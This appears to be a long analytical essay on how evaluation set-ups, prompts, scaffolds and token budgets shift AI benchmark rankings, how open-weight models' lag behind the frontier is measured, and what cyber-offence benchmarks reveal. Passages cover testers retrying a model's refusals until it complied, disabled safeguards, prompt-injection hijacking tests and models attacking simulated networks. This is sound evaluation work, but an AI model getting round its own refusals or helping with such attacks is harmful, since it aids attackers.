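Evaluators who self-host a model control its reply limits and settings, but their choice of inference engine still affects scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared several engines with a reference engine. The largest drop was ten percentage points, for Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B on a test of school arithmetic. But the order of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, mainly because most of the models were far apart in ability. The choice of engine is most likely to change the order of models with similar scores, such as GLM-5.2 and V4.

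### Eight bits per weight

CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit original. A common 8-bit format has only eight steps between 1 and 2, so a weight of 1.3 becomes 1.25, while a 16-bit format can have 1,024 steps. Each rounding error is small, but a model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil a long answer.

According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, mathematics problems that need long working expose damage from quantisation that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot therefore tests hosts on AIME 2025, a set of such problems.

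Quantisation alone doesn't seem to reduce GLM-5.2's performance much. DeepInfra and Nebius both list 4-bit versions, yet Artificial Analysis puts DeepInfra at 73% of the reference and Nebius at 100%. Other choices by the host must explain most of that difference.

The 8-bit version is the right choice for a claim about what Z.ai's customers get, since Z.ai seems to serve it too. The 16-bit version would be safer if the claim is about the most that the published weights can do.

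### The prompt from Z.ai

CAISI used Z.ai's prompt for its mathematics benchmarks. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, and CAISI doesn't say why. Writing the explanation that the prompt requires may have helped the model solve more problems, in which case the prompt brought out more ability. Alternatively, the scoring program may have missed correct answers that came in another format, in which case the prompt corrected a scoring error.

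V4's mathematics scores in the July table match the ones CAISI published in May, before GLM-5.2 was released, so V4 almost certainly ran with a different prompt from GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 had scored 5 points lower on each of the three mathematics sets, it would have been behind V4 on all of them. Its average lead over V4, with the four domains weighted equally, would have shrunk from 2.3 points to 1.0. If it had scored 10 points lower on each set, its average would have been slightly below V4's.

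CAISI was right to use the better prompt, since solving a problem after a sensible request shows that a model can solve it. But the same effort for V4 might have raised its scores too. V4 already scored 96–97% on these tests, so it could gain less than five points on each, but even an average gain of two points would have put it ahead of GLM-5.2 in mathematics.

An effect of 5–10% is large for such a simple test. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so that difference could be due to chance.

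### The scaffold

Scaffolds have larger effects. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold shifted SWE-Bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Across three scaffolds, the two models scored from about 55% to 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

A scaffold can hurt one model more than another because developers train models on particular ways of calling tools. A model that has learned to edit files with one command may struggle with a scaffold that offers another. The interface between scaffold and model can also affect scores. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

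For most tasks with tools, CAISI uses a plain Inspect scaffold called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". It has few features that could suit one developer's model better than another's, but it also lacks many that make commercial coding agents effective. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do.

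### What a token budget pays for

CAISI's budget counts weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each distinct token it reads counts as 23% of a token, and every reading of it, including the first, adds another 2%. Repeats add up because the scaffold feeds the whole conversation back to the model at every turn.

Suppose a task begins with 3,000 tokens of instructions, and each turn adds 1,000 tokens from the model and 2,000 from its tools. At turn $k$ the model reads $3{,}000k$ tokens. Over 100 turns it reads $3{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100)$, or 15.15 million, of which 300,000 are distinct. The weighted total is

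$$100{,}000 + 0.23 \times 300{,}000 + 0.02 \times 15{,}150{,}000 = 472{,}000,$$

which is just inside the limit of 500,000 for a SWE-Bench task.

Rereading uses the most tokens, and its total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. A limit of 1 million tokens, as in PortBench and CTF-Archive, therefore allows 156 such turns, while a limit of 500,000 allows 103. A wordier model that writes 4,000 tokens per turn would get only 56 turns from 500,000 tokens.

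Whether a token limit is fair to a wordy model depends on what the evaluator wants to hold equal. Longer answers take more resources to produce, so a limit on tokens is roughly a limit on resources. CAISI's limit of 300 messages for ExploitBench, by contrast, allows wordy and terse models the same number of turns.

The same weighted token total can also cost different amounts on different models. CAISI's weights resemble OpenAI's pricing for GPT-5.4 mini. In May, OpenAI charged 1/6 of that model's output price for new input and 1/60 for repeated input, while DeepSeek charged 1/2 of its output price for new input and 1/240 for repeated input. At the prices CAISI gives, the 100-turn attempt above would cost about $1.79 on GPT-5.4 mini and $1.09 on V4, though its weighted total is the same on both.

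UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens on its main cyber range sounds far more generous, but it seems to count reread tokens in full. AISI estimates that a full run on V4 costs $1.19, or about a cent per million tokens, which is possible only if nearly all the tokens are reread. Unless the scaffold trimmed the conversation, the model in the example would reach the limit in about 257 turns, after writing only about 257,000 tokens.

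### Reproducing the developer's scores

CAISI reran two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's results, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, and reports that it reproduced both results. This is a check on CAISI's set-up, since a wrong chat template or a tight reply limit would probably have lowered both scores. AIME problems require long reasoning, so the match is also fair evidence that 8-bit weights did little harm to performance. For V4, CAISI reproduced only the GPQA result.

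But GPQA scores are easy to reproduce. When Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA scores with its own runs, it found no significant difference for any of the top models tested. Almost every competent set-up reaches the same result, so CAISI's result can't show that its set-up was especially good. The test is also too small to reveal minor losses. GLM-5.2's GPQA score has a standard error of 2 points, about as large as its biggest directly measured lead over V4.

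The check also doesn't cover tool use. A faulty parser could discard a quarter of a model's commands, which would lower its scores only on the software and cyber benchmarks. Moonshot's verifier tests for this with a separate test of tool calls and a full run of SWE-Bench. CAISI could have done a similar check by running SWE-Bench in a developer's published scaffold and comparing the result with the developer's score.

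### Effects as large as the gaps

The table sets some of these effects beside the gaps between the two rivals.

| What changed | Model and test | Difference in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-Bench Verified | up to 15 |
| Scaffold | GPT-5, SWE-Bench Verified | up to 11 |
| Host | gpt-oss-120b, tool calls | up to 15 (37 against 22) |
| Inference engine | Llama 3.1 8B, school arithmetic | 10 |
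| Prompt | GLM-5.2, mathematics | 5 to 10 |
| Whole set-up | V4, SWE-Bench Verified | 7.0 |
| Whole set-up | GLM-5.2, ExploitBench | 2.6 |
| *Largest directly measured gap* | *GLM-5.2 and V4* | *2.1* |

Most of the large figures are extremes, and a careful evaluator would avoid the worst hosts and engines. Much of each effect would also cancel out if both models ran in the same set-up. But a rank that depends on gaps of one or two points is reliable only if the set-up affects both models almost equally, and nobody has shown that any set-up does.

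The ExploitBench row compares GLM-5.2's two official scores, 21.4% in the July 8 assessment and 24% in the July 23 joint report by UK AISI and CAISI. The benchmark has 16 kinds of flag for progress towards a working exploit. If all 16 are available for each of the 41 flaws, there are 656 flags in total, and the scores correspond to about 140 and 157 of them.

The joint report doesn't explain the difference. For the July 8 score, CAISI had rewritten the benchmark to run in Inspect, adjusted its scaffold to match the official one closely, and turned on AutoNudge, an option that presumably prompts a model to continue when it stops early. The later score may have come from a different version of the software, a different server or further attempts.

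The discrepancy hardly affects comparisons with the American models, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% in the July assessment and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. It also doesn't undermine the finding that Kimi K3, at 32%, was better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits. CAISI's table has no ExploitBench score for V4, but if V4 had scored within two or three points of GLM-5.2, their order could have depended on which of GLM-5.2's two figures was used.

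### Safeguards off for one side

CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled. The public versions of these models have filters that may block a request to write an exploit, and ordinary customers can't switch them off. GLM-5.2 and V4 had no such filters because CAISI ran the bare weights. All the models kept their trained refusals, and CAISI didn't test versions with those refusals removed.

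These settings suit an evaluation of what each model can do. If a filter stopped Opus 4.8 after three messages, its ExploitBench score would reflect the filter rather than the model's skill at hacking. An evaluator who wants to compare the state of the art in two countries, or to know what a model could do for someone who got past the filters, has to switch the filters off.

A customer choosing a model for a given job and a defender who wants to know what attackers can use today both need a different test, one that runs the models in their public configuration. With filters on, Opus 4.8 might score below GLM-5.2's 21.4% on ExploitBench, though it scores 38.1% without them. When CAISI ran ten ExploitBench tasks on models in their public configuration to measure how soon each one stopped helping, GLM-5.2 never refused. If GLM-5.2 ranked high on a list of usable hacking models, its lack of filters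 would be part of the reason.

Neither open-weight model had filters, so this difference can't have affected the relative ranking of GLM-5.2 and V4, but trained refusals could have. AISI reports that V4 occasionally refused cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The testers retried until it complied. An evaluator who counted the first refusal as a failure would have given V4 a lower score for the same ability. Anyone with the weights can retry as often as they like, so AISI's method gives the better estimate of what V4 can do.

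### Whether standard set-ups hold open-weight models back

Some testers think evaluators underrate open-weight models by putting them in unfamiliar scaffolds with fixed token limits. The evidence on scaffolds gives this some support. Epoch AI found that the choice of scaffold matters especially for weaker models, and Kimi K2 Thinking's score varied more across scaffolds than GPT-5's. AISI says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" the maximum capability of open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

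*DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) makes a related objection about cost. Lebovic ran models on his ten unpublished hacking scenarios with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. A full round cost $3.57 with V4 and $129.24 with Claude Opus 4.7. V4 alone was weaker than GLM-5.1, but the two often succeeded on different scenarios. When Lebovic took the better of their two results on each scenario, the pair matched Opus 4.7.

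That comparison gives the open-weight side two attempts at every scenario and Opus 4.7 one. Lebovic defends this by arguing that money limits most real users more than tokens do. He has a point about what open-weight models can do as a group, but the pair's result can't raise either model's individual rank. Opus 4.7 would presumably also have gained from a second attempt.

The argument for testing every model with the same set-up is that exceptions are hard to limit. A developer can blame any disappointing score on the wrong scaffold, and an evaluator who makes an exception for one model has no good reason to refuse the next. Epoch AI also warns that adapting a scaffold to each model can turn into tuning it to the test. Closed-weight models have specialised scaffolds too, so making exceptions only for open-weight models would bias the comparison in their favour.

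Some evidence also suggests that tight token limits weren't the main problem. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI gave models 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it ran a larger set of tasks with 50 million tokens, each open-weight model matched the same closed-weight models as before. On the cyber range, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled around the eleventh. AISI can't say whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long task going. A better scaffold might help with the second problem.

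Evaluators could reduce the conflict between the two ideals by giving every model the same amount of tuning, on practice tasks that don't count towards the score. CAISI already does something similar in its security tests, which measure whether hidden instructions in an email or document can hijack a model. For each model, it picks the attack that works best on one set of scenarios, then measures that attack's success on another. CAISI could choose a prompt and scaffold for each model in the same way, and publish the result beside the score from the standard set-up.

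Until someone does this, agreement between different set-ups is the best evidence that a rank doesn't depend on one of them. GLM-5.2's lead over V4 in cyber has this support. CAISI found it using self-hosted weights and the ReAct scaffold. AISI, which ran the open-weight models on servers other than the developers' own, also found GLM-5.2 ahead on both short tasks and cyber ranges. In Lebovic's tests, even the older GLM-5.1 beat V4. The small leads in science and mathematics have no such support, and the one in mathematics could disappear with a change of prompt.

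## "Months behind the frontier": turning a score gap into time

CAISI places GLM-5.2 about six months (187 days) behind the American frontier by matching it to GPT-5.2. Other estimates of its lag range from 3.4 months to nearly seven. Some of this spread comes from the choice of tests, and the rest comes from the arithmetic used to convert scores into dates.

### Two ways to compute a lag

Let $F(t)$ be the leading group's frontier on date $t$. For a model that comes out on date $t_m$ with score $s$, the lag is

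$$L = t_m - \min\{t : F(t) \ge s\}.$$

The time gap is the number of days from when the leading group first had a model at least as good as the new one to the new model's release.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed-weight model first reached its score to when its weights came out. The scores are from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, because the firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337, and its weights were published on November 4, 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had become the first closed-weight model to reach that score 64 days earlier.

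The frontier moves only when a model sets a new record, so a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) scores 150.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025) scores 153.5, and Kimi K2.6 (April 20, 2026) scores 151.6. Going by these two closed models, Kimi K2.6's match is Gemini 3 Pro and its lag is five months. If it had scored 1.6 points lower, its match would have been GPT-5 and its lag more than eight months.

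The other method replaces the steps with a straight line. CAISI takes each country's record-holders, the models that scored higher than every earlier model from that country, and fits a line through them by least squares. It starts with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. If the American line is $a + gt$, where $g$ is the gain per month, then

$$L = t_m - \frac{s - a}{g},$$

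and the lag between the two countries is the horizontal distance between their lines. No single release can shift this lag by months, but the method assumes that the frontier moves at a steady pace. In May 2026 CAISI got about the same answer both ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5 from eight months before, and the American frontier tended to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

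### From an error in points to an error in months

If the frontier gains $g$ points a month, an error of $\Delta s$ points in a model's score becomes an error of about $\Delta s / g$ months in its lag.

CAISI rated V4 at 800 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 28 points either way. CAISI calls GPT-5 similar, so we can assume it also has 800. GPT-5.5, which has 1260, came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, so the frontier gained an average of 54 points a month. At that rate, V4's 28-point margin of error equals about half a month. If GPT-5's rating has an equally large and independent error, the gap between the two is uncertain by 40 points, which makes the sampling error in "eight months" only about three weeks.

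The assumption that the frontier advances at a steady pace is the shakier one. The frontier gained an average of 33 points a month in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026 and scored 999. It then gained an average of 103 points a month in the eleven weeks to GPT-5.5. A 40-point gap equals 1.2 months at the slower pace and 0.4 months at the faster one.

Epoch AI's error intervals look much worse, but they probably overstate the uncertainty in the lag. The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4, which is below GPT-5, to 159.3, which is above GPT-5.4 Pro, a model released six weeks before Kimi. The index gained only about one point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so taken at face value, Kimi K2.6 could have been anywhere from more than eight months behind to slightly ahead. But most of the recent models have intervals of much the same lopsided shape, about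 3 points down and 8 up, which suggests that they share much of the error. A shared error hardly affects the lag because it moves the open-weight model and its closed match together.

### Two models and ten lags

Respectable estimates can support describing V4 as either close to the frontier or far from it. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that applies the step method to Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, puts V4 2.2 months behind, while CAISI estimates eight months. The table lists the lags of V4 and GLM-5.2 at release.

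| Model | Tests | Closest earlier model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | DeepSeek's own benchmarks, as read by CAISI | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| V4 | Intelligence Index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| V4 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| V4 | AISI, cyber range | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
| V4 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | about 8 |
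| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber range | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

DeepSeek's benchmarks overstate V4's capabilities, as the comparison with CAISI's unpublished tests suggested. The two AISI rows differ because the narrow tasks each test one skill, while the range requires a long chain of steps. Both models are further behind on the range. CAISI's overall suite also gives a lot of weight to long tasks with tools, which may be why its figures are closer to the range results.

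The choice of index also affects which model counts as the first to reach a level. On the Intelligence Index, V4 matches Sonnet 4.6, which was released in February 2026. On Epoch AI's index, Sonnet 4.6 wasn't a frontier model at release, because Gemini 3 Pro had already scored higher three months earlier. An open-weight model that equalled Sonnet 4.6 on every test could therefore be two months behind on one index and five on the other.

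### The UK study of July 2026

UK AISI's July study, which supplied four of the table's rows, is the most careful public attempt to measure the lag in one field. It used 70 narrow cyber tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. AISI grades the tasks by who could typically solve them: 18 for someone technical with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

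At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most cyber-capable models of four months earlier. The match at expert level is weak evidence by itself because that level has only eight tasks, and solving one more on every attempt raises a model's score by 12.5 percentage points.

On the simulated network "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. AISI found broadly similar results on its other ranges, but it treats all the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges.

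AISI summed this up as a gap of 4 to 7 months. That range fits GLM-5.2, but V4's result on the network is outside it. V4 scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the cyber frontier, so V4's gap must be more than 7 months, though this result doesn't show how much more.

For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. The institute's full suite now has 96 tasks, but it used the 70-task subset to compare results over time. That makes the fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 months more credible than most such comparisons, although AISI hasn't published the 2025 results model by model.

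The models had the same token limit, but the open-weight models cost less to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 cost $0.28. An equal dollar limit might therefore have shortened the open-weight models' lags.

Work by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder, shows how much a longer attempt can matter. Lyptus measured the length of the hacking tasks that models can manage, in hours of human work. Since 2024 that length has doubled every 5.7 months, and open models trail by about 5.7 months, so they manage tasks roughly half as long. But when Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, its task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the same rate. An evaluator who gave only one side the larger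 budget could create or erase the whole lag.

### The day on which the count stops

In October 2026, Barry estimated that open-weight models, led by GLM-5.3, were 6–7 months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index. That seems to match the top of AISI's range and to exceed GLM-5.2's four-month lag on narrow tasks, but the difference comes largely from the dates being compared.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the estimate. GLM-5.3 has 160 points, between GPT-5.4 with 157 and GPT-5.5 with 162. If the frontier rose steadily between those two models, it passed 160 around April 3. Epoch AI published the estimate 6.4 months later, on October 16. But Z.ai had opened GLM-5.3 to users on August 14, and the lag to that date is 4.4 months.

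The lag at release measures how closely the developer followed the leaders, while the lag counted to today measures how old the best available open-weight capability is. The second lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. Neither figure is very exact here, since Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Raschka gives both figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days behind when the weights came out, and 93 days behind on December 3. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot had opened the model to users on October 23, with the weights to follow. Measuring to that date gives a third figure, 52 days behind Fable 5.1.

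Even the 64-day figure comes from one model on one index, so it shouldn't be taken as the general distance between open and closed models. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi had 55 points at launch and Fable 5.1 had 53, so Fable 5.1 wouldn't count as its match. Only Opus 5.5, with 58, was ahead. On three new cyber ranges, however, AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, which represents the closed frontier of June 2026, so the lag there is four or five months.

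Raschka also separates open-weight models by country. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on December 1. So on this index, the claim that "open-weight models are two months behind" was true of only one company, a Chinese one.

According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report in September 2026 put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, and the models still lag on some benchmarks. In May, Epoch AI had estimated the same average lag since January for open-weight models from any country.

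Epoch AI also gives the average gap in points. It was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. For 8 points to equal four months, the frontier would have to gain two points a month, about twice its average pace between those two releases. Four months may therefore be an underestimate.

### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

Both claims have data behind them, and part of the dispute is about whether to measure the gap in points or months. Suppose open-weight models stay exactly eight months behind. While the frontier gains 33 points a month, they are 264 points behind. If it speeds up to 103 points a month and stays there, the gap eventually grows to 824 points, although the lag is still eight months. On a chart of scores over time, the vertical distance between the two lines grows while the horizontal distance stays the same.

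CAISI's May chart seems to support the first reading, since V4 was 460 points below GPT-5.5 and the American frontier had risen by more than half that distance since February. But CAISI wrote only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, which describes a steady lag.

For the lag in months to grow, the followers have to be slower than the leaders. Say that the leading frontier gains $g_c$ points a month and the following one $g_o$. In one month the followers cover ground that took the leaders $g_o / g_c$ months, so the lag changes by

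$$1 - \frac{g_o}{g_c}$$

months per month. If the leaders gain 54 points and the followers 45, the lag grows by a sixth of a month every month, or two months a year.

A difference of that size is hard to detect with a handful of models. Suppose each country has six record-holders, evenly spaced over 15 months and scattered around their line by about 50 points. The standard error is then 4 points a month for each slope and 5.6 for the difference between them. To differ by two standard errors, the followers' slope would have to be about 11 points a month below the leaders'. At a pace of 54 points a month, the lag would then be growing by two and a half months a year. Two lines could therefore easily spread apart on such a chart even if both countries were improving at the same rate.

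CAISI's next report, by contrast, seems to show the gap narrowing, from an estimated eight months for V4 in May to six for GLM-5.2 in July, but the tests changed between the two reports. The July list drops ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles, on which V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points, and adds ExploitBench.

The dates give reason to suspect that this mattered. GLM-5.2 came out less than two months after V4, but its American match, GPT-5.2, came out four months after V4's match, GPT-5. If both matches are right, Chinese developers covered four months of American progress in less than two. Yet GLM-5.2 leads V4 by about two points on the eight benchmarks they share, which looks small for that much progress.

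A rough calculation shows how much the missing puzzles could explain. Leaving abstract reasoning out of the May scores cuts Opus 4.6's average lead over V4 by about 30%. If the 199-point gap in their ratings shrank in proportion, V4 would gain about 60 points on Opus 4.6. At the pace of progress from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, that is nearly two months, so V4's lag would fall from eight months to between six and seven without any change in the model. CAISI could settle this by publishing V4's rating on the July scale.

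Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* instead lists a rise in the average lag, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. This comparison has a similar weakness, because the scale changed between the two estimates. In October, Epoch AI described the average gap as about 7 points, similar to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, but in the scores published with the May estimate those two models are only 2.7 points apart. A change from 7 points to 8 therefore doesn't show that the gap grew, and a one-month difference between two averages is weak evidence that the lag did.

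Longer series don't settle whether the lag is shrinking either. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the Intelligence Index, the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The decline looks steep when measured from that peak but almost disappears when measured from Llama 3.1.

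Equal scores may also have been weaker evidence of equal usefulness in the past. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If this is right, open-weight models have caught up in usefulness by more than the change in the gap from 130 days to 95 suggests.

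AISI's figures are the best evidence for a trend, because the institute kept the tasks the same. Based on these figures, the lag on cyber tasks probably shortened between 2025 and mid-2026. In December AISI concluded that the gap had since "broadly held", although that result came from new ranges. The evidence doesn't establish a trend in either direction for general capability.

### Models that nobody outside can use

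All of these lags count from the day a closed-weight model came out, but developers have their models earlier. Mantell and Stewart note that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public on October 13. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders of important software, so an evaluator who counts only models on general release leaves it out. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models.

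A lag measured against public models is a lower bound on the lag behind the best model that exists. Let $G(t)$ be the best score of any model that exists on date $t$, released or not. $G(t)$ is never below the best public score, $F(t)$, so $G$ reaches each score no later than $F$ does, and a lag measured from $G$ is at least as long. The gap in points is also a lower bound, because the best unreleased model may score well above the public leader.

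The bound applies to what the public can download. It doesn't measure how far one company is behind another, because open-weight developers also have their models before release. If Anthropic and Moonshot each hold a model for three months before release, the delays cancel, and the public lag equals the distance between the companies. If Moonshot holds its model longer than Anthropic does, the public lag overstates that distance.

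### When the next jump will be matched

A lag measures how quickly the leaders once gained a certain number of points. It doesn't determine when the followers will close the remaining gap, which depends on how fast they improve from now on. V4, which has a lag of eight months, was 460 points below GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If Chinese models went on to gain 54 points a month, one would match GPT-5.5 in January 2027. At 103 points a month the date would be September 2026, and at 33 it would be June 2027.

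Averages of past lags also leave out levels that no open-weight model has reached yet. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag for that level is still unknown, so today's average would omit it even if it turned out to be two years.

AISI warned that the 4-to-7-month gap in its July result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps in cyber capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those jumps were some of the largest the institute had seen. A reader who added 4 to 7 months to April anyway would have expected open-weight models to match them between August and November.

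That guess was fairly accurate. GLM-5.3 came out in August and scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. In September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". But this is one jump in one field. The record-setting open models on the Intelligence Index have been 2.2 to 9.8 months behind at release, and someone planning for the next jump would need to allow for at least that range.

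## From a score to what the model can do in the world

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 tied at 60 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, but GLM-5.3 is much better at writing exploits. In separate government tests on the same 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 reached the most severe outcome seven times and Kimi K3 never did. A government therefore can't use a general rank to infer how much a model would help an attacker.

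Training probably accounts for much of the difference. According to Axios, Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a more speculative explanation for Kimi K3's weakness. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such outputs would contain little about hacking.

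### What ExploitBench measures

ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how much control the model can gain through it. A scoring tool runs the submitted code and records which milestones it achieves. The first are reaching the faulty code and causing a crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run instructions of the attacker's choice. Each milestone earns points, and a model that reaches the last one earns all 16 points for the task.

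The table combines results from UK AISI and CAISI, with decimals from The Decoder, and from Japan's AI Safety Institute, as 日本時事新聞 reports them.

| Model | Tester | Average score (%) | Tasks with arbitrary code execution, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest US models | UK AISI and CAISI | 76.2 | 20 on average |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 32.2 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI | 24.4 | 0 |
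| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute | 52.1 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japan's institute | 32.6 | at most 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's institute | 21.0 | 0 |

Because tasks earn partial credit, the average score poorly predicts how often a model achieves code execution, the most severe outcome. The strongest US models score 2.4 times as high as Kimi K3, but they achieve code execution on about half the tasks, while Kimi K3 achieves it on none. Kimi K3 may still be able to do it occasionally, since zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%.

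GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 out of 16 points (61%) on ExploitBench in CAISI's September evaluation, 日本時事新聞 reports. CAISI gave the model three attempts at each task and kept the best, while the Japanese institute made one attempt. For its own figure of 54.4%, Z.ai credited each task with every milestone reached in any of three runs, according to its model card. Keeping the best of several attempts is reasonable for estimating what a persistent attacker could do. But CAISI's 61% for GLM-5.3 isn't directly comparable with Kimi K3's 32%, because the joint report doesn't give the number of attempts behind Kimi K3's score.

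The Japanese institute also warns against reading its results as successful attacks on a browser. The test runs V8 alone, while a real browser surrounds the engine with protections such as a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. The flaws are already public, so a model may have seen analyses of them or even exploits in training. The test doesn't measure whether a model can find unknown flaws.

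Z.ai's own results show how much a model's rank can vary between related skills. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, and it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247 on ExploitGym, a six-hour test of exploit writing.

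This is a problem for Kimi K3's overall cyber rating, which is based on ExploitBench alone. If Kimi K3 were unusually good or bad at exploits compared with its other hacking skills, the rating would be wrong in a way that its confidence interval doesn't cover, because the interval accounts for the small number of tasks (41) but not for skills that none of them test.

### Attacks on simulated networks

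"The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step cyber range, tests whether a model can keep a long attack going. In the joint test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged only about 15 steps. The two most reliable closed-weight models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but its one success shows that it can complete an attack of this kind. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

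The words "weakly defended" matter because the range has no active defenders or detection tools, so a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Its designers also built in a path for an attacker to follow, which a real network may not have.

The missing alarms affect how much a difference in success rates matters. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that defenders notice a failed attempt with probability $d$ and shut the attacker out. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these things happens, and the attempts are independent, the chance of eventual success is

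$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}.$$

If nobody is watching, $d$ is zero and the attacker always gets in eventually, whether the model succeeds in 10% or 30% of attempts, so the better model only saves time and money. If defenders notice half of the failed attempts, the attacker's chances of getting in are 18% and 46% respectively, and if they notice nine in ten, 11% and 32%. Success rates from a range without alarms are therefore most informative about poorly monitored networks, where even an unreliable model is dangerous. The success rate matters more against well-monitored networks, but the range overstates it because defenders could also interrupt an attempt before it finishes.

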